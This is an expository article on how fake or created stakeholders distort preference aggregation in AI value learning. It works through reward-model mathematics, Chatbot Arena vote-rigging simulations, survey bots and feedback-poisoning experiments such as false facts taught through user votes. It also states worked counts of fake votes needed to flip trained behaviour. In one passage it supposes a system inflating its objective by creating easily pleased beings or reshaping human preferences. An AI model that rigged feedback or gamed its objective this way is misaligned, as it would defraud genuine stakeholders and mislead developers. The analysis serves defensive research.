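# Preference aggregation for value learning when stakeholders can be manufactured

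## What is a manufactured stakeholder, and why would a value-learning system count one?

Value learning is an approach to building AI in which a system learns what to aim for from evidence about what people want, instead of pursuing a goal its programmers wrote down. People want different things, so most proposals also need preference aggregation, which combines many people's preferences into one objective. Economists and political scientists have long studied this step as social choice, usually with elections in mind and assuming the voters are already known. That assumption is less safe with AI, because someone can register a thousand accounts or run a thousand copies of a program. If the system counts each one as a person, whoever made them gets a thousand people's worth of influence.

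Here, a stakeholder is anyone, human or not, whose preferences count in deciding a system's values. A manufactured stakeholder is one that somebody adds to change the result. It may be fake, with no separate person behind it, or created, meaning a real new being. A genuine stakeholder is one who would have counted if nobody had tried to change the count.

### Three proposals for learning from many people

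Developers usually train a chatbot on people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers to match those picks, and the developer then trains the chatbot to score well. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper that opposes aligning AI to aggregated preferences, still describes this as the dominant technical approach.

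Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, these machines start out unsure what those preferences are, so they must learn them from what people do. He says it is an open research question how such a machine should choose when its actions affect more than one person.

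In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI do what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever those wishes agree. Unlike in a plain majority vote, a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%.

All three rest on a thesis that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out in order to criticise, that AI systems serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of those people's aggregate preferences. It is debatable whether chatbot training falls under that thesis. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought that AI systems built on social choice were still rare and mostly for research. But in *Social Choice Should Guide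 AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that fitting one reward model to the judgments of diverse people already aggregates their preferences, though in an opaque and flawed way. That seems right, since a procedure can aggregate preferences without being called a vote.

### Rankings, utilities and aggregation rules

A ranking lists options from best to worst but doesn't show how much better one is than the next. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. Russell traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 treated value as an internal quantity rather than an amount of money. A proposal like Yudkowsky's needs something like utilities because they capture strength of preference, but adding them up only makes sense if one person's 7 means the same as another's.

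An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or objective. The choice of rule matters more than a newcomer might expect. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

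The same ballots can elect any of the three options, depending on the voting rule. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, which is C with six, and transfers those six ballots to their second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rule breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

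### Who is on the list?

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover, and that designers must make three choices before they can aggregate anything. The first is standing, or whose preferences count. A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing to them but not to others who breathe its exhaust. The second is measurement, or how the system finds out what each individual wants. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to have different preferences depending on whether the system watches her drive or gives her a questionnaire. The third is aggregation, or which rule combines the individual preferences.

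Baum says designers cannot leave these choices to the system because any procedure for consulting society already needs a list of whom to consult. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) argue similarly in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that aggregating people's views does not remove the moral commitments a designer must make, but only moves them somewhere harder to see.

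A value-learning system can count manufactured stakeholders because its designer defines who has standing with a description, such as "everyone now alive" or "anyone with an account", rather than a list of names. The system then counts whatever appears to fit, regardless of why it came to exist. A fake stakeholder doesn't fit the description but passes the check that the system can carry out. Even a perfect check would count a created stakeholder, because it really does fit.

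Different rules for who counts invite different kinds of manufacture. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, bases it on currently existing humans. A commenter on the page imagined people arguing for other rules. Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes a machine could plausibly extrapolate, which would give people a reason to build such creatures. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow current influence, so making a crowd of penniless copies would give their maker no extra weight. Dennis would count every human who has ever lived, and nobody can add people to the past. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations, which would favor people with many descendants.

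### Where manufacture fits among other manipulations

In the later paper Baum sorts the ways of tampering with a social choice. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that alters society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the manipulator better. Some manipulations happen in the design of the system and others in its implementation, when the rules stand but someone changes what they apply to. Crossing that distinction with the three design choices gives a small grid, with examples of this sort:

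| | Design | Implementation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | Count only one's allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | (none) |

Creating stakeholders belongs in the same category as killing rivals, because both change the population without changing the rule about who counts. Baum points to states that have pursued fertility policies partly to keep one group in the majority, and have forcibly sterilised members of other groups. He adds that if AI systems had standing, someone could mass-produce them to dominate the social choice, perhaps just by copying software onto new hardware.

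Fake stakeholders fit the grid less neatly. The closest cases in the paper are hacking and adversarial input. Hacking can add votes, and Baum classes it as design. Adversarial input is data that someone has doctored so that the system misidentifies who has standing.

Baum's definition is also broader than manufacture because it covers good manipulations such as, he suggests, the women's suffrage movement. Suffrage campaigners changed who counted, but the women already existed and had preferences of their own. Extending standing to existing people is not manufacture, however much it changes the result.

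### Four kinds of manufactured stakeholder

The simplest manufactured stakeholder is a fake account. One person signs up many times and answers as if they were different people. Conitzer and colleagues note that this is a concern for internet votes but not for a faculty meeting where professors raise their hands. Developers have recruited many of their raters through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk, a setting closer to the internet vote.

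Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a closely related case. Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to speak vulgarities by talking to it repeatedly. Baum likens this to "vote early and often" and thinks that one vote per individual might have done better. The minority did not need fake identities because Tay gave more influence to users who interacted with it more. If a system instead gives each individual one vote, people can gain influence by creating fake identities, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the system can tell individuals apart.

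A simulated participant is a prediction of what somebody would have answered. Conitzer and colleagues propose using such predictions openly. Developers would train a model on real raters' judgments and facts about the raters, use it to predict the ratings of a large sample of invented profiles that match the affected population, and aggregate the results. This is honest, and it could give weight to people whom nobody has time to ask. But whoever draws up the sample decides how many simulated farmers it includes, and adding another takes almost no effort. Simulated participants become manufactured stakeholders when someone pads the sample to get a result. They are normally fakes, but Yudkowsky discusses the possibility of a simulation so detailed that it is itself a person, which would count as a created stakeholder instead.

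Stakeholders can also be manufactured by copying an existing mind. Suppose an AI system has standing, and the company that runs it starts a million more instances just before a decision. If each instance is a separate being, the company has deceived no one, because there really are a million more beings, all with the original's preferences at the moment of copying. Baum, drawing on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, warns that copies could "drown out" the human population. But he is also uneasy about disenfranchising AI systems merely because they would win the vote, which seems to him like what the white minority did in apartheid South Africa.

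The last kind is a new being whose maker chooses what it will want. Someone who wants a river dammed could build minds that care about little except damming it. Fertility policy is an earlier, cruder version of this, and it is much less reliable because children may grow up to disagree with the government that encouraged their birth. This kind overlaps with copying, since one can copy a mind and then edit it, but someone who designs new minds does not need to find anyone who already holds the desired preference.

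### How this differs from changing minds or misreporting

Someone who wants a different result can also try to sway the existing population by argument, advertising, propaganda or force. In Baum's grid, this is manipulation of measurement. Some of it is plainly good, and his examples include ethics teaching. It doesn't change the number of stakeholders, so a propagandist can win over at most everyone who already exists, while a manufacturer can keep adding stakeholders until the money runs out. A converted person also had earlier preferences, which give others some basis for asking whether the change was fair, but a being designed to want the dam had no earlier preferences to compare.

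The two methods can work together. Baum points out that if there are many artificial minds of one type, a single cyberattack might alter the values of them all.

Misreporting is different again, because one real voter casts one false vote. A rule can be immune to misreporting and still be vulnerable to extra voters. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's answer out of ten, where one gives it 3 and two give it 6. If the system takes the average, the first rater can lower the result from 5 to 4 by entering 0. If it takes the median, the middle value, the result stays at 6 despite the lie. But if the same rater opens two extra accounts and honestly enters 3 from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3.

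### Headcount as input and headcount as outcome

In all of these cases, someone outside the system adds stakeholders to change the objective it learns. Headcount is then an input to that objective, and even one addition can matter. Baum uses a classic case in which three individuals rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Under the Borda count, all three options tie at 3 points. Adding one copy of the ABC individual raises A to 5 points and B to 4 while C stays at 3, so A wins.

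Headcount can also be an outcome of the system's own actions after it has its objective, which can cause trouble even if no outsider cheats. Suppose a system maximises the sum of everyone's utility in a world of 100 people. With a given budget, it can either raise each person's utility by 1, for a gain of 100, or build 500 easily pleased beings with a utility of 1 each, for a gain of 500. If the new beings count, it builds them. Russell worries about a related incentive for AI systems to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Creating easily pleased beings serves the same end without changing anyone's existing preferences.

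Philosophers call this subject population ethics. *Population Ethics*, a chapter on utilitarianism.net, explains that utilitarians agree one should promote the sum of well-being when the number of people is fixed, but that the question becomes harder when actions change how many people there are. Robert Nozick raised a related objection in 1974 with his "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Derek Parfit replied, in an argument that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* takes up, that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than ours, but not a population millions of times larger.

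The distinction matters for defences because checking identities can keep fake accounts out of the input but does not stop a system from creating real beings when its objective rewards their existence. The two roles overlap whenever a system keeps relearning its objective from whoever exists at the time. Yudkowsky would start from humanity's billions "as they exist today" but let the first result decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. If a later round can admit newcomers, beings that the system creates in one round may influence its objective in the next.

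## How do extra stakeholders change what a model learns?

When a developer trains a chatbot on human feedback, the stakeholders are in practice the annotators who compare its answers. Their preferences reach the chatbot only through the reward model. An extra annotator therefore affects the chatbot only to the extent that their comparisons change the reward model's scores, and anyone can calculate that change with the standard formulas.

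### From comparisons to behaviour

The usual method assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that people tend to pick the answer with the higher one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking players from the results of their matches, turns this into a formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

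Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the loss, a measure of error that the developer tries to make as small as possible. Each recorded comparison adds one term to it:

log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

The term is close to zero if the reward model scores the winner far above the loser, and large if it has them the wrong way round. If there are only two answers, A and B, and a share p of the comparisons favours A, the total loss is smallest when the model predicts that A wins with probability p. The reward gap r(A) − r(B) is then ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

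The last step trains the chatbot. It starts from a base policy, meaning the probabilities with which it already gives each answer. The developer rewards it for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting away from the base policy. Under ideal conditions the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. (Many papers use β for the strength of the penalty instead, so that a larger β means a weaker push.)

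### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The reward gap is ln(60/40) = 0.405 in A's favour. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often, the trained chatbot gives A with probability 0.60 when β is 1 and 0.88 when β is 5.

Now someone registers 40 fake annotators who all pick B. The count becomes 60 to 80 and the gap becomes ln(60/80) = −0.288. A's probability falls to 0.43 when β is 1 and to 0.19 when β is 5, although none of the 100 genuine annotators has changed their mind. Other numbers of fakes give these results:

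| Fake votes for B | Reward gap | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | −0.154 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 40 | −0.288 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 60 | −0.511 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

With two answers and an even base policy, the formulas imply that the chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its votes raised to the power β. At a β of 1, the chatbot reproduces the split among the annotators. At higher values it exaggerates the lead of whichever answer is ahead, so the fake votes that carry B past the tie change its behaviour the most. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can turn a small error in the rewards into a large change in behaviour. Here, with β at 50, the twenty-first fake vote alone lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.30.

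The loss has one term for each comparison, regardless of who made it. If the platform lets one of B's 40 genuine supporters judge the pair 41 times, B again has 80 votes, with the same result as adding 40 fake accounts. The people who taught Tay to swear had this kind of influence.

### The Borda theorem

With three or more answers, the scores no longer follow from one ratio of votes, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained in the standard way still ranks answers exactly by the Borda count from the previous section. An answer's Borda score is equivalent here to the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the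 underlying equation back to the mathematician Zermelo.

The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where the derivative with respect to each answer's reward is zero. This requires each answer's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score, to equal the win rate predicted from the fitted rewards. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the reward for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

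Among the 23 voters from the previous section, C led B by 25 Borda points to 24. A reward model fitted to all their comparisons would therefore score C highest, even though 13 of the 23 prefer B to C. One more annotator who ranks the options B, A, C would raise B to 26 points and leave C at 25, and the developer would then train the chatbot towards B.

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects reduce the judgments on each pair to a single label, the majority's choice, before they fit the reward model. The result then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the 60/40 example, the first 19 fakes would leave the label at A, the twentieth would produce a tie, and the twenty-first would reverse the label. This protects answers with a comfortable majority but makes it easier for a few fakes to reverse a close contest.

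Real reward models satisfy the theorem's conditions only roughly. They see few comparisons, and the developer relies on them to generalise to answers and prompts that no annotator has judged. Whatever a fake annotator teaches may therefore affect answers to questions that the fake never saw. (The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicate answers, but there the copies are among the options and not among the annotators.)

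### Why annotators are interchangeable

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the annotator's identity "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model as input. Developers combine everyone's comparisons into one anonymous pool. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also describes this practice as standard. If two annotators disagree, the method treats their answers as two noisy readings of one true reward. On that assumption, adding annotators is always useful because each one provides more readings of the same reward.

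The assumption can mislead even when nobody cheats. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps American high school students with college applications. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could pay for college. The mix of customers determined this outcome, and someone who adds manufactured annotators changes the mix on purpose.

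Voting theorists usually want anonymity, which means that the result does not depend on which voter cast which vote. An anonymous election still has a roll of voters, and officials cross off each name once. Pooled comparisons are also anonymous, but they have no roll, so training treats two comparisons the same way whether they came from two people or from one. It also treats created stakeholders the same way as fake ones, so forty new beings who sincerely preferred B would change the reward by exactly as much as forty fake accounts.

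Comparisons and rankings record which options a person prefers but not how strongly, so genuine stakeholders cannot make up for being outnumbered by caring more. A low-income student who badly needs to hear about a grant counts the same as a fake account whose owner has no interest in college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking of options by average utility, even with unlimited data.

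The paper's remedy is a reward model that learns a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the judgments. The paper tests this on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The method is useful for finding disagreement, but it would not reveal the forty fake annotators, because the group is about as divided with them (43 to 57) as without them (60 to 40).

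### Models trained on corrupted preferences

A few experiments have tested how bad feedback affects a trained model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on the same helpfulness and harmlessness dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the comparisons. Wu then measured the reward margin, which is how much higher a model scores preferred answers than rejected ones on average. The smaller model's margin halved when 16% of the comparisons were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 33%.

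Those figures are for random swaps, a mild form of corruption because they push in both directions. In the 60/40 example, forty fakes make up 29% of the enlarged pool and turn A's lead into a deficit. If a fault instead swapped 29% of the original votes at random, A would still win by about 54 to 46. Random swaps below 50% can weaken a majority but, on average, cannot reverse it. Wu's thresholds are therefore little help in estimating how many one-sided annotators a reward model can tolerate, and the number could be much smaller.

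Wu's more worrying result is that swapped labels can be hard to detect. Developers commonly check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scores the preferred answer higher. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to make most people suspicious. Wu then had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let the corrupted reward models choose the best. With 50% of the labels swapped, the labels carried no information, and the chosen answers were no better than random picks. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady apparent improvement. Statistical tests detected the corruption, but they required either several trained models or a reward model known to be clean.

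Asking annotators to check their own records may not help much either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they noticed the swap 9% of the time.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes could teach a model false facts, such as the existence of an imaginary animal called a wag. Chatbot companies often train on such votes as well as on paid annotation. The researchers used models with 7 billion parameters. To find an upper limit, they first gave themselves direct access to the training data and made 10% of 2,000 examples false. The trained model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers,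 while its score on a general knowledge test barely moved, from 63.2% to 62.9%. The researchers report that a single user without this access, using only prompts and votes, can also cause lasting changes for everyone through hundreds of interactions.

How many false votes an attacker needs seems to depend on the question. *LLM Hypnosis* cites evidence that the absolute number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, which would mean that a larger dataset offers little extra protection. In the 60/40 example, by contrast, only the share matters. One likely reason for the difference is that genuine users had never voted on wags. A few false votes are the only votes on a subject that nobody else has rated, but an attacker has to outnumber the genuine voters on a question that thousands of people have already judged.

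Theory also gives some grounds for hope. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports a 2025 proof that an attacker who can only add false preferences may need a large set of them to mislead a model trained on a fixed dataset. It also reports 2026 work in which reversing a small, well-chosen subset of the existing labels was enough. Someone who can only create annotators is in the weaker position because they cannot change the labels that genuine annotators have already recorded.

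### Rigged votes on a leaderboard

The largest set of data comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as a developer does with annotators' comparisons, but it scores whole models instead of single answers. The studies below all used past or simulated votes. None trained a chatbot on the results, so they are evidence about how the formula responds to extra voters, not about what a trained model would do.

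Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated adding new votes to about 1.7 million real ones covering 129 models. In one run, about 27,000 extra votes with the usual mix of opinions raised a small Microsoft model by one place, while rigged votes raised it by 15. Across several models, 20,000 rigged votes, little more than 1% of the total, raised a model by an average of about 4 places with a simple strategy and about 10 with a more efficient one. With the efficient strategy, a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank.

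When Min and colleagues added up to 100,000 honest votes from other users, the rigged model lost only about one place. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results, but the efficient strategies still gained 6 or 7 places at the strictest setting they tested. Such a filter also throws out honest voters with unusual opinions.

Places near the top are more valuable, and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many votes it would take to gain them. In its simulations, moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes, and moving another from fifth to first took 3,127. The fifth-place model already had 47,703 votes, so the manipulator needed to add about 7%. But the site chooses which models a visitor sees, so the manipulator would have had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes.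 Limiting how often each visitor can use the site therefore makes manipulation considerably harder. The site's operators already had such limits and protection against bots, and they were adding logins and more tests to check that users were human. They said they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the rankings.

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) found that if 10% of votes were of poor quality, they could change a model's rank by up to 5 places. This was true whether the votes came from visitors who did not care about the answers or from those who wanted a particular model to win.

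Part of the explanation is that the leading models are so close together. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of real votes whose removal would change the ranking. Removing just 0.003% of them, or 3 in every 100,000, could change which model came first. A very large electorate can therefore still produce a fragile winner. Adding the same share of votes might not have the same effect, because the removed votes were the most influential ones the researchers could find. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written questions, were much more robust.

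Huang and colleagues point out that developers consult these leaderboards when they design new models, so a rigged ranking could indirectly influence training. None of these studies measured that effect.

### Who is answering the questions?

Surveys are relevant because researchers and AI developers recruit from some of the same online platforms. These studies cover who gets into the pool of respondents, and none involved training a model on the answers.

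In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI program that fills in surveys while posing as a person. It takes on an age, income, education and home state, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the trick questions that survey researchers usually use to catch careless people and crude bots. A one-sentence instruction was enough to change its opinions. The program named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time, but 12% of the time after an instruction never to answer negatively about China.

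Westwood then calculated what such respondents could do to a close election poll. He took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fakes would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. He calculated these numbers from published polls, without inserting any fakes. A manipulator would also have to get the fake accounts onto the survey panel and have the pollster select them. Westwood thinks that polls that contact people at random by telephone or post are probably immune.

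Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's paper overstated the danger and conflated several different risks. The journal that had published the paper rejected their reply, and they disclosed that one of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and that another used to advise it. Still, they had a point, because showing that a program can pass as human does not show how many such programs are in use.

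In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested for AI agents among online survey respondents. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI programs, and kept the five that best separated the two groups. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the five. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed, not much above the in-person rate. On Mechanical Turk, reached through CloudResearch, 41% failed. A 2026 survey can't establish how many of the annotators developers recruited on Mechanical Turk in earlier years were human.

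Some people who failed the tests may have been pasting in text or looking up answers, so 41% is not a firm count of AI respondents. Whoever they were, they shifted the group's apparent moral opinion, perhaps without anyone intending it. The last question asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. With everyone included, the Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33, far above the 0.86 of the people interviewed in person. Without the suspected AI respondents, it averaged 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person group was small enough to be due to chance.

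These results also qualify Westwood's. When Zhang and colleagues ran autonomous AI programs with an improved version of his instructions, their tests caught every one. Only a program whose designer knew the tests in advance escaped, and it was not given one of the five. That program cost $6.23 to run per completed survey, which paid $1. The loss would deter someone who fills in surveys for money, but not someone willing to pay to change the result.

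The best-known flood of fake opinions came in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in its 2021 report *Fake Comments* that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not consented. A 19-year-old college student submitted more than 7.7 million opposing repeal, under invented names.

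The commission was not holding a vote, so it could treat a million copies of a letter as one argument. No model learned from those comments, but a reward model fitted to them as votes would have counted every copy. There would have been about four fake stakeholders for each genuine one, and the model's ranking would have depended largely on which side had produced more fake comments.

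## How many extra votes does it take under ordinary voting rules?

To count extra voters, we need a rule that gives a result for an electorate of any size, and conditions on how the results for different electorates relate to each other. *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (Smith, 1973) took this approach. Its conditions, and later versions of them, single out a family of rules for which we can calculate how many extra votes a given result requires. This family includes the Borda count, which a standard reward model follows.

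### Two conditions on growing electorates

The first condition is reinforcement, which requires that if two separate electorates choose the same option, their union chooses it too. If a developer's raters in Kenya choose answer B, and so do its raters in Canada, B should also win when their ratings are pooled. If there are ties, the union should choose exactly the options that won in both places.

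Under some common rules, an option can win in each of two districts but lose when they merge. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, gives an example in which each district holds a runoff among three options. In the first district, A is eliminated and B beats C by 10 to 7. In the second, B has 8 of the 15 first places and wins outright. When the districts merge, C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and A beats B by 17 to 15.

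The second condition, continuity, requires that enough copies of one electorate outweigh any other electorate. In an electorate nα + β, made of n copies of α and one of β, every winner must also be a winner in α alone once n is large enough, so β can at most break a tie. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) notes that the condition has several names. Smith called it the Archimedean property. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, preferred "overwhelming majority", because a tiny bloc should not overturn the decision of a vast one.

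But α can be a single voter who ranks B first, with β as everyone else on the list. Nearly every rule gives a lone voter their first choice, so B wins in α. Continuity then implies that enough copies of that voter make B win, whatever everyone else prefers. The condition that protects a large majority from a small minority therefore also guarantees success to anyone who can make enough copies, and an anonymous rule cannot treat the two cases differently.

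Giving up continuity doesn't help much. Suppose a rule elects the plurality winner, the option with the most first places, and breaks ties by Borda score. If A and B tie for the most first places and A has the higher Borda score, A wins. A million copies of that electorate are still tied, so one extra vote for B makes B win. This violates continuity and means the rule has lost its protection against small blocs. It still doesn't protect against large blocs, because enough copies of a B supporter give B the most first places.

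### Why the conditions lead to scoring rules

Under a scoring rule, each ballot gives every option a fixed number of points based on its rank, and the option with the highest total wins. Under plurality, a ballot gives one point to its first choice and none to the rest. Under the Borda count with three options, it gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third.

Smith studied procedures that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. He required that if two groups of voters each prefer A to B, the combined group does too, and that the procedure treat all options alike. He proved that any such procedure is a points system, possibly with further points to settle ties, and that the tie-breaking points are unnecessary if the procedure also has the Archimedean property. The economist H. Peyton Young proved the corresponding result in 1975 for rules that choose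 winners rather than rankings. As *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) restates it, an anonymous, neutral and continuous rule satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a scoring rule, provided there are infinitely many potential voters.

Smith and Young assumed that a ballot is a ranking. Myerson allowed any finite set of possible ballots, so his set-up also covers approval voting, where each voter approves as many options as they like. He ensured anonymity by recording only how many voters cast each type of ballot.

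His proof shows where the points come from. For every pair of electorates, one in which B alone wins and one in which A alone wins, it subtracts the second's count of each type of ballot from the first's. If some of these differences, perhaps with repeats, added up to zero, merging the electorates that chose B would produce exactly the same pile of ballots as merging the ones that chose A. By reinforcement, that pile would have to elect B alone and also A alone, which is impossible. Since the differences can never cancel out, a flat boundary through zero has all of them on one side or on the boundary itself. The direction of that boundary gives each type of ballot a fixed weight for B against A. Continuity handles the borderline cases, and neutrality allows one set of points per option to replace the separate weights for each pair.

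Myerson also showed that if a voting rule satisfies reinforcement, a ballot whose addition can change the winner from A to B in one situation cannot change the winner from B to A in another. Someone who manufactures voters under a scoring rule therefore knows which of two candidates each extra ballot favors without knowing how anyone else voted.

### Seventy against thirty

Suppose 70 genuine voters rank the options A, B, C, and 30 rank them B, C, A. Someone who wants B to win adds copies of the B, C, A ballot.

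| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borda, genuine voters only | 140 | 130 | 30 |
| Borda with 6 copies | 140 | 142 | 36 |
| Plurality, genuine voters only | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Plurality with 41 copies | 70 | 71 | 0 |

The Borda count needs only six copies for two reasons. The 70 voters who prefer A each give B a point for second place, so A starts just 10 points ahead. Each copy also ranks A last, so B gains two points on A instead of one.

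If the leader is M points ahead and each copy gives the challenger d more points than it gives the leader, the challenger ties after M/d copies and wins with the next one. Here a tie takes 10/2 = 5 copies under Borda and 40/1 = 40 under plurality. If several rivals are ahead of the challenger, it needs enough copies to overtake the one with the largest M/d. If d is zero, no number of copies is enough. This can happen under a rule that gives a point to every option except a voter's last, because a voter who ranks the options B, A, C gives B and A one point each.

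M grows with the electorate but d does not. With 700,000 voters against 300,000, B needs 50,001 copies under Borda and 400,001 under plurality. A large electorate is therefore harder to capture if each copy takes resources to create, although the number of copies needed stays at about 5% of the genuine voters under Borda and 40% under plurality.

Borda can take as many copies to capture as plurality, or more. If the copied voter ranks the options B, A, C, each copy gives B only one more point than A, so B needs 11 copies. If all 100 genuine voters rank the options A, B, C and the copied voter ranks them C, A, B, then C needs 201 copies under Borda, compared with 101 under plurality.

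Mixing different ballots sometimes takes fewer extra votes than adding identical copies. In the 70/30 example, extra votes can make C win under Borda even though every genuine voter prefers B to C. This takes 101 copies of the ballot C, B, A, because each copy also gives B a point. A mixture of 71 ballots is enough if 41 rank C, B, A and 30 rank C, A, B, which gives final scores of 172 for C, 171 for B and 170 for A. Anyone who can design new voters, or invent fake ones, can choose such a mixture.

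### One more than everybody else

A cruder calculation covers many more rules. Suppose someone adds n + 1 identical voters to n genuine ones. The added voters are then a majority of the 2n + 1 voters. Under any rule that elects an option whenever a majority ranks it first, their favourite wins, even if every genuine voter ranks it last.

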